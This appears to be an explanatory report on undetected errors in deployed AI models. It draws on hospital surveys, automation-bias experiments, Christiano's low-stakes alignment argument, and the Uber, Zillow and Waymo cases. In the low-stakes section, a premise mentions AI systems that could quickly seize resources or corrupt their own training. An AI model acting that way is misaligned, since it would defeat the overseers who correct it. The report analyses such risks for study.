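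Both AI models nevertheless tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Sun and colleagues also found accurate paths and underestimated strength, but the cause here may be different. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones, and the AI models' predicted intensities were close to ERA5's even after developers had tuned the models on other data. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would make this error even on storms like those in its training data, and a test against ERA5 would not reveal it.

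## Surveys and experiments on whether people check the outputs

Outsiders can check weather models, but often only the hospital using a risk model has both its predictions and the patients' outcomes, so errors may go unnoticed unless someone there looks for them. Surveys measure how many organizations say they look for such errors. Experiments test whether a person who sees a wrong output while working on a case will notice it.

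### How many hospitals test their models

In 2023, 65% of U.S. hospitals used predictive models integrated with their electronic health records, according to the American Hospital Association's annual survey on information technology. From the same survey, researchers led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota found that 61% of the hospitals with such models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% for bias, as reported in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

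The second figure, 44%, is the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias. The other 56% includes the 29% of hospitals that tested some or a few. These figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the same survey and the next one in more detail.

| Type of evaluation | All or most models, 2023 | Some or few, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Some or few, 2024 | "Don't know", 2024 |
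|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 17% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 29% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after deployment | Not asked | Not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

More thorough testing became more common within a year. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer, yet the last column shows that nearly one in five did not know whether anyone evaluated the models after deployment. If the "don't know" answers belong to the same total as the others, only 3% to 5% of hospitals said they did not do a given type of evaluation.

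Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, counted how many hospitals combined the three types in 2024. They included hospitals whose models were not integrated with the health record, and their figures are somewhat lower. About 47% did all three for most or all of their models, and 33% did none that consistently.

In the 2023 data, testing was more common in hospitals that had developed their own models, had high profit margins or belonged to a larger system. Hospitals were less likely to test models used for billing and outpatient follow-up than those used for clinical care. Nong's team suggested possible reasons for not testing, including cost, a lack of technical staff and a belief that nobody requires it, but the survey did not measure these. If developers train their models mainly on records from large hospital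 systems, the hospitals that test least may also have the patients who differ most from the training data.

All these figures come from one person's answers at each hospital, and about half of the hospitals responded in 2024. "Evaluated for accuracy" can also cover very different tests. A hospital that tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on every score up to discharge could truthfully have reported a local evaluation, even though such a test does not show how late the warnings came.

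The 2024 questions on evaluation covered only predictive models, and hospitals have since adopted generative AI quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that drafts clinical notes from a recording of the visit. Everson and colleagues found that in 2024, 40% of hospitals that consistently did all three types of evaluation already used generative AI, compared with 61% of those that did only one. Many of the hospitals that did all three planned to start within a year.

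### What the 9% figure counts

Only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

The 2024 review that they cite made a narrower count, using the public summary documents for 692 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by 2023. Of these summaries, 62 (9.0%) reported a prospective study for post-market surveillance, which follows a device's performance once it is on the market. A manufacturer can monitor a device without such a study, or run one without mentioning it in the summary. Because 63% of the summaries did not give the number of people in the device's tests, the absence of a surveillance study from a summary is weak evidence that none exists. The 9.0% figure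 also does not cover monitoring by the hospitals that use the devices.

Other public records give little sign of thorough follow-up either. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* linked 34 of the devices authorized by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events and found many fields missing, vague or inaccurate. The database also doesn't record how well a model's training data represent its patients. Even if a doctor reported a harmful extrapolation error, the report would be unlikely to identify it as one.

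### Obstacles to monitoring

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources on monitoring in many industries and sorted the obstacles they mention into 19 kinds. The table shows some of these obstacles and how many sources propose at least a partial solution to each.

| Obstacle | Sources that report it | Sources that address it |
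|---|---|---|
| Organizational and skill gaps, including unclear responsibility | 30 | 10 |
| Choosing what to monitor and how closely | 19 | 9 |
| Labels that are late or missing | 15 | 8 |
| Badly set alarm thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Telling real shifts from normal variation | 9 | 18 |

The most common obstacle, mentioned in 31 sources, is finding which part of a system caused a problem. Organizational gaps come second, and missing labels appear half as often. Twice as many sources offer ways to measure shifts as report difficulty measuring them, but for missing labels, more sources report the problem than offer solutions. Developers seem to have concentrated on monitoring that software can do without labels or organizational changes.

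These are counts of sources rather than people. Only about a third of the mentions come from interviews, surveys and similar studies of practitioners. The rest come from descriptions of monitoring methods and tools, many of them on the websites of companies that sell the tools and so have reason to stress the problems their products solve. The low count for missing labels is also poor evidence that they matter less, because an organization without labels may not know which errors it has failed to catch.

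The review found little evidence that the tools work in practice. Of 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate it in a live system. Detection and alerts are mostly automatic, but people still do much of the work of setting up monitors and finding out why they raised alarms.

### Unclear responsibility

An alarm is useless if everyone who sees it assumes someone else will investigate. The review by Naveed and colleagues groups unclear responsibilities with divided ownership and missing skills in one category, organizational gaps, so fewer than 30 sources may mention unclear responsibility specifically.

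In the 2024 hospital survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. The most common were a special committee (66%) and department heads (60%). Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where operating staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model. That works if each group has a defined task. The survey did not ask how the groups divided the work, so a hospital that reported three groups could have three layers of checks, or each group could be relying on the others to check.

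Responsibility is also divided between hospitals and the companies that supply their models. Hospitals often can't inspect the models, and the companies may never see what happened to the patients. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, argue that hospitals can't do the monitoring alone. They want policymakers to consider requiring suppliers to provide for it as a condition of deployment, and suggest that a professional body such as the American College of Radiology could oversee it.

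### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

A doctor who looks at each case might catch a model's mistakes even without formal monitoring, but automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against the available evidence, makes this less likely. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. With each image, the radiologists saw a suggested rating from a simulated system that they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

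| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The table compares results after right and wrong suggestions but doesn't include unaided reading, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a separate simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below baseline, while correct advice greatly improved it.

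A 2026 experiment recorded where radiologists looked as they read mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI's suggestions were false negatives. Readers also fixated less often and for less time in those cases. This suggests that the readers who missed these cancers often did not look carefully enough to disagree with the AI.

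AI can also make people more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. They gave various reasons for changing a rating, including that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

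The size of these effects in ordinary practice is uncertain. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and a product with that error rate would probably not stay in use for long. If the AI were wrong in 2% of cases and inexperienced readers reacted as they did in the experiment, their overall accuracy would be about 78%, compared with about 62% at the experimental rate. But readers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, because someone who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions in a row has less reason to check the next one. A session of 50 images can't show whether this would outweigh the benefit of having fewer errors.

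The researchers also chose which suggestions would be wrong. Extrapolation errors may be harder to catch than errors chosen this way, because the feature that caused the model's error can also mislead a person. In tests by Bungert and colleagues, for example, the malignant skin lesions that classifiers got wrong looked like benign ones.

### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give reasons with their advice, which could help a doctor find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent and confident wording increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. Explanations in general don't reliably help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

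*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested doctors on rare blood diseases. Lists of possible diagnoses from a language model significantly improved the accuracy of less experienced doctors, who were the least able to judge the model's answers, but not that of specialists. When the answers were biased, much of the gain disappeared, and asking the model for further reasoning or analysis did not restore it.

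Doctors also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so the doctors who had it can't simply have copied all its answers. But general distrust of a model is a poor safeguard, because it makes people reject right answers along with wrong ones.

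### When people resist wrong advice

Some experiments found much weaker automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in an artery). The table shows how often readers rated these scans as unremarkable.

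| Readers' experience | Without AI | With the AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The very experienced readers were no more likely to be wrong with the AI than without it. An expert can examine the spot marked by a false alarm of this kind and dismiss it, but when an AI misses something, there is no mark to examine. With so few readers in each group, the result may reflect the skill of a few individuals, but it fits the wider finding that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

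In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read an X-ray themselves before they saw the AI's reading. Correct AI feedback then raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. Among students, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.0 points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 9.6. The loss from incorrect feedback is far smaller than the gap in the mammography experiment. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but people who have already given an answer can compare it with the AI's.

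With these figures, the feedback would improve the average accuracy of all participants if the AI was right in more than 26% of cases (4.8 divided by 18.2), or 42% for students. This is a strong argument for using such a system overall, but the feedback would mostly reduce accuracy on a group of patients for whom the AI is nearly always wrong.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' information for specialists, and it provides the best evidence from real clinics. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. So the doctors do not seem to have adopted the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison can't show whether they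 would have caught a serious mistake, because it did not look separately at the cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

Dratsch has suggested that people check more carefully if they feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA News, the Radiological Society of North America's news service. Outside the laboratory, people also notice errors that disrupt their work, as nurses did when sepsis alerts surged in 2020.

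### Warnings that a model is uncertain

A warning could direct a doctor's attention to the cases an AI model is most likely to get wrong. Fang and colleagues developed a monitor for AI models that detect bleeding in brain scans. It runs five separately built models on the same scan and shows how many agree with the main one. It doesn't require access to the main model's internal workings, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product.

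They used nearly 3,000 scans to weigh the errors that such warnings would catch against the false alarms. When the main model classified a scan as showing a bleed, warnings improved accuracy however common bleeds were. When it classified a scan as showing no bleed, warnings gave modest gains if bleeds were common, but false alarms often outweighed the benefit if bleeds were rare.

Suppose the main model clears 1,000 scans, and the monitor flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

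| Missed bleeds among 1,000 cleared scans | Missed bleeds flagged | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 10 | 6 | 99 | 6% |

In the second row, a radiologist would have to recheck about 17 scans to find one missed bleed, and might start to ignore the warnings. Fang and colleagues used only the models' outputs to calculate the likely benefit. Their result shows when a warning contains useful information, but they did not measure how radiologists responded.

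The monitor's performance also differed by patients' sex, age and race. Fang and colleagues think this is probably because some groups were rare in its training data or differed from the patients in the test. If the main model's training data lack the same patients, the warnings will be least reliable for the patients the model is most likely to get wrong.

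## How the harm depends on what the model is used for

The effort worth spending to find a model's error depends on how much harm the error can do. A radiologist may be willing to recheck 17 brain scans to find one missed bleed, because the bleed can kill the patient, but rechecking 17 film recommendations to find a bad one would not be worthwhile.

### Expected harm as a product

While a systematic error continues, its expected harm is roughly the product of five numbers:

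harm = N × u × e × h × D

N is the number of cases per day, u is the share that are unfamiliar to the model, e is the error rate on that share, h is the average harm per error, and D is the number of days until detection. As an illustration, suppose a film service and a hospital use models with the same u and e.

| | Film recommendation | Patient triage |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per day | 10,000,000 | 200 |
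| Share of unfamiliar cases | 2% | 2% |
| Error rate on unfamiliar cases | 30% | 30% |
| Errors per day | 60,000 | 1.2 |
| Average harm per error | $0.01 | $20,000 |
| Harm per day | $600 | $24,000 |
| Harm in 300 days | $180,000 | $7.2 million |

The triage model does 40 times as much harm as the film model, even though the film model makes 50,000 times as many errors. The hospital would have to find the error in 7.5 days instead of 300, or cut the error rate from 30% to 0.75%, to reduce the harm to the film model's level. Cutting detection time reduces harm in the same proportion as cutting the error rate, and may be easier if the model has never seen patients of this kind.

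### Errors that nobody can undo

The average harm would be $20,000 per error if one wrong triage decision in 500 led to a death, valued at $10 million, and the others did no harm. In 300 days, the model would make 360 errors. The chance that none would be fatal is (499/500)^360, or 49%. About half of hospitals in this position would therefore see no harm, and the rest would lose at least one patient.

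If the hospital learns of the error only when a patient dies, then at 1.2 errors a day it would take 417 days on average to find out. The harm by then would be $10 million, even if the staff withdrew the model within the hour. If they instead compared triage decisions with later diagnoses, they could find ten wrong decisions in a little over eight days, with only a 2% chance that one of them had been fatal. This works only if most errors do no lasting harm, because if every error were fatal, a patient would have died before the staff found even the first one.

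### One model in many organizations

The formula also leaves out whether errors occur together. Suppose each of 100 hospitals builds its own triage model, and each model independently has a 5% chance of failing on a particular kind of patient. On average, five hospitals will have the problem, and there is about a 1% chance that more than ten will. If all 100 buy the same model, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that every hospital has the problem.

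When organizations share a model, a person wrongly rejected by one can also be rejected by the others. If five lenders each wrongly reject 20% of a certain kind of applicant and their errors are independent, all five reject only one such applicant in 3,125. If they all use the same model and it rejects the same people at every lender, all five reject one in five.

Sharing a model between hospitals also has an advantage. A group of patients too small to study in one hospital may be large enough across 100, and one correction can reach every hospital that uses the model. But someone has to collect and check the outcomes, which can take years, as it did with Epic's sepsis model.

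### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), drew a related distinction in *Low stakes alignment*. A setting is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. Christiano argues that distribution shift does little damage in such a setting. The argument depends on four premises:

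1. No small group of decisions can do much harm. This also excludes AI systems that could quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training.
2. Developers keep collecting data on the decisions the model actually makes, and can retrain it quickly compared with the period they care about.
3. The data show correctly how good each decision was.
4. Retraining on these data corrects the model's behaviour.

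If all four conditions hold, a model may perform badly for a while after its inputs change, but it will adapt before the total harm becomes large. Developers then don't have to anticipate every unfamiliar case, as they would in a high-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can cause lasting damage before the model is retrained.

Christiano also states the goal mathematically. Let ρ be the largest difference that one decision can make, k the number of decisions before the model can learn from a given one, and T the total number of decisions. The total loss, compared with a model that behaves as people intend, should grow no faster than ρk√T. The average loss per decision is then at most on the order of ρk/√T, which shrinks as T increases.

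Late labels can make the bound useless even when every decision is minor. If one decision can cost at most $1 and labels arrive 100 decisions late, the bound after a million decisions is 10 cents per decision, ignoring the constant factor. With a delay of 10,000 decisions, the bound is $10, which guarantees nothing because no decision can cost more than $1. Bringing it down to $1 takes 100 million decisions.

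Proofs of such bounds exist for convex loss functions, which have no false low points where training could get stuck, but the loss functions of neural networks are not convex. Christiano acknowledges this but expects something similar to hold for neural networks in practice, and knew of no experiments that clearly contradicted that expectation.

### Small errors that nobody notices

The weakest premise for deployed models is that the data reveal the errors. Christiano accepts that nobody can calculate the true value of every decision, partly because feedback on some facts takes years. With selective labels, the feedback may never arrive.

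Suppose an electricity company uses a model to estimate monthly bills, and the training data contain no homes with a new type of heat pump. The model overestimates these homes' bills by $5 a month. Few customers would notice or complain, but with two million such homes, the overcharge comes to $120 million a year. If the company retrains the model on bills that customers paid without complaint, the model's own overestimates become the labels, and retraining will preserve the error.

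This setting fails to meet Christiano's definition of low-stakes only because of the delay. Each decision costs $5, but there is no limit on the number of decisions made before a correction. Christiano warns that when people can't understand an AI system's actions, a situation could similarly deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" without any sudden shock. An organization that wants to treat a use as low-stakes therefore needs evidence that each error is small and that it would notice a small, steady error.

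### The death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
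|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

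The software detected the woman but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

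The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The software then planned only a gradual slowdown, because its designers had programmed it not to brake hard when doing so could no longer prevent a collision. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

Extrapolation may explain the unstable classifications. A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road could well have been rare in the training data, but the investigation didn't establish what those data contained. The discarded positions, the missing provision for jaywalking and the braking delay were design decisions. Uber later changed these and other parts of the software and ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash. In that simulation, the software classified the woman correctly and began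 to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber tested several changes together, so the simulation doesn't show how much the classifier alone mattered.

Other protections also failed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the probable cause was that the operator in the driver's seat was looking at a phone instead of monitoring the road and the system. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the car's radar could interfere with Uber's. The board also cited Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors.

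The operator's inattention was partly a predictable effect of automation. The NTSB cites research in which people were worse at detecting a system's failures when the system rarely failed. This supports the concern that radiologists might catch a smaller share of an AI's errors when those errors are rare.

The problem went undetected for many months, until the crash revealed it. Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. By then, its vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The fleet's accident record gave little warning. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016, 33 involved another vehicle hitting Uber's, and none involved Uber's car hitting a pedestrian. But Uber knew that people jaywalk and had trained its operators for it, so the danger was foreseeable even without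 a previous accident.

### Zillow's losses on homes

Zillow runs property websites and publishes the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it began buying, renovating and reselling homes through a business called Zillow Offers. The business had to forecast each home's price three to six months ahead, and it aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even, as Zillow Group (2021) told investors. Results swung from a gain of 5.76% per home in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth.

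On November 2, 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for homes in the third quarter than it now expected to get back. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company had bought 9,680 homes in that quarter and sold 3,032. The write-down comes to about $31,000 per home bought, or 8% of that year's average selling price of $387,600. Zillow Group's annual report (*10-K*) lists a pre-tax loss of $881 million for the whole division in 2021, including operating costs and interest. Zillow also cut about a quarter of its more than 6,400 jobs.

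Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting, saying "our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," as quoted in Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). Barton described the recent rise in prices as unprecedented. If so, the model had to extrapolate, which may explain part of the error. But the relation between a home's features and its price was also changing, and working out how much each cause contributed would require access to the model and its data.

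People may also have overruled the model. Investors suing Zillow allege that its models underestimated how fast prices were rising, so it was buying too few homes, and that managers then raised offers by an average of 4% to 8% above the prices that the algorithm and the company's pricing analysts had indicated. These allegations appear in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), an order that allowed most of the case to proceed. The same court's later order, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), gives the alleged increase as up to 7%. If the allegations are true, deliberate increases could account for much of an 8% shortfall. No court has yet decided whether they are true, and a trial is set for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

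Zillow may also have overpaid because sellers choose which offers to accept. Only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. Suppose offers are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 3%, and only the tenth of sellers with the most generous offers accept. Zillow would then overpay by 5.3% on average. Similarly, a reinforcement learning system picks actions whose value it overestimates. Real sellers also care about speed and convenience, which would weaken this selection effect. The effect also can't explain the swing from profit to loss unless it grew much stronger within a few months.

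The delay before Zillow acted is hard to measure. The true label for each forecast was the home's resale price. A shortage of contractors held up renovations and sales, so the labels came even later than planned. Zillow paused new purchases on October 18, 2021, citing the backlog. Two weeks later, the bank KeyBanc reported that Zillow was offering many homes for sale at less than it had paid. That suggests a delay of roughly one to four months for the homes bought in the third quarter.

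However, Zillow's second-quarter gain of 5.76% was an earlier sign that its forecasts were well off, since it was almost three times the limit the company had set itself. The error was in the profitable direction, and people have less reason to investigate errors that make money.

Each purchase was a minor decision for a company with $3.2 billion in cash and investments. The loss became large because Zillow made thousands of similar purchases before it could learn from them, and because a market-wide change pushed the errors in the same direction. The total loss is the quantity ρk in Christiano's bound, here about $31,000 on each of 9,680 homes.

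### Robotaxis and school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because some had failed to wait. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus and then drove on before it had turned off its signals.

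The timing suggests a software change more than extrapolation. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers software from the August 20, 2025 release until the November 5 release. School buses are common on American roads, and cars that had already stopped had evidently responded to something. Two driving rules may have conflicted, since the recall report also mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles. A learned component could still have misjudged when the stop was over, but there is no direct evidence of this.

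Cameras on the buses recorded the violations. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 from the start of the school year in August, and nobody reported any injuries, according to Good Morning America. The federal investigation began on October 17, 58 days after the faulty release, although Waymo may have known about the problem earlier. The NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists media reports as the trigger for the investigation. Without the cameras, a car that passed a bus and hit nobody might have drawn no complaint, and few uses of AI have an independent camera where errors occur.

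Waymo had updated all the affected vehicles by November 17, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Yet the school district reported another violation on December 1, as well as five in November, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. In one recorded case, a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road, according to a letter from the district quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Because the cars shared a system, Waymo could send a correction to all of them, but this did not immediately end the problem, and if the correction was incomplete, every car had the same gap.

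A later recall is a more likely example of extrapolation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an unoccupied Waymo car that encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on April 20, 2026. Deep water on a road is much rarer than a school bus, but a missing rule about floods could produce the same failure, so the event alone doesn't establish the cause. Waymo changed its operations the same day. A car in deep water is hard to miss, and because this one was empty, the company could learn from the failure without endangering a passenger.

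### Scoring severity, frequency and detectability

Engineers were grading failures with methods such as failure mode and effects analysis long before machine learning became common. In this method, a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and gives each one three scores, usually from 1 to 10. The severity score measures how bad the consequences would be, and the occurrence score measures how often the cause is likely to arise. The detection score is high if existing checks are unlikely to catch the problem before it reaches the user. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

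| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor film recommendation | 1 | 9 | 8 | 72 |
| Wrong triage of an unfamiliar patient, with routine review | 10 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
| The same, without review | 10 | 3 | 9 | 270 |

Scoring detection separately is useful for silent failures because the team has to consider who would find an error and how, even if the model is usually accurate. In the example, the lack of a review more than quadruples the priority of the triage error.

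But multiplying the scores can mislead. The poor film recommendation gets a higher product than the reviewed triage error, although the triage error can kill someone. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 10 can be more than ten times as bad as a severity of 1. In 2019, American and German car industry associations published a joint handbook that replaced the product with a table of priorities, which gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

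A more serious limitation for extrapolation errors is that the team can only score failures it has listed. Uber could have listed jaywalking, because its operators had seen it. A team assessing a sepsis model in 2018 could not have listed COVID-19 as a source of false alerts, but it could have included a broader entry such as "patients with a new disease" and asked what would reveal the resulting errors.

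### The high-risk category in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, grades AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. High-risk systems include products, or safety components of products, that already need an independent safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as many medical devices. They also include systems for listed purposes, among them hiring, exam grading, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, but not film recommendation.

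Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Organizations that use the systems must monitor them, assign people to oversee them, and generally keep their logs for at least six months. Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. These deadlines don't help anyone notice an error sooner, because they start only when someone learns of the incident. The duty to analyse performance matters more for failures that go unnoticed, but the analysis can be only as good as the available labels.

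As adopted, the Act was to apply most high-risk rules to the listed purposes from August 2, 2026, and to regulated products from August 2, 2027. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028.

The Act's high-risk category covers only some of the harm in the three cases, so a use outside it can still be dangerous or expensive. The category does not include models that a company uses to price homes it buys, because the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and Zillow's losses fell mainly on its shareholders and staff. The Act also leaves road vehicles largely to separate EU laws on vehicle approval.

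### Uses that become more important

A grade assigned before deployment may become too low as people rely on a model more. Zillow's Zestimate began as an estimate that homeowners could look up. In February 2021, Zillow began using it as an initial purchase offer in some markets without first involving a pricing expert, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's summary of the complaint. An error that would previously have misled a homeowner could then cost the company tens of thousands of dollars.

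The AI Act covers some changes of this kind. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The European Commission must also review the list of high-risk purposes every year and can add new ones after considering, among other things, how widely people use a system and how easily its results can be reversed.

Reliance on a system can also grow while its stated purpose stays the same. For example, the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, but staff may gradually stop reading the original files and accept the system's summaries. General-purpose language models are even harder to grade in advance, because one user may ask for a film recommendation and the next may describe chest pain.

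Expected harm also grows with the number of cases. If 100 hospitals adopt the triage model from the first example, its expected harm rises from $24,000 to $2.4 million a day. They would have to find the error in three days instead of 300 to keep total harm the same. Organizations can decide in advance which changes require a new assessment, such as a tenfold rise in cases, the removal of a human check, or the first time an output triggers an action automatically.
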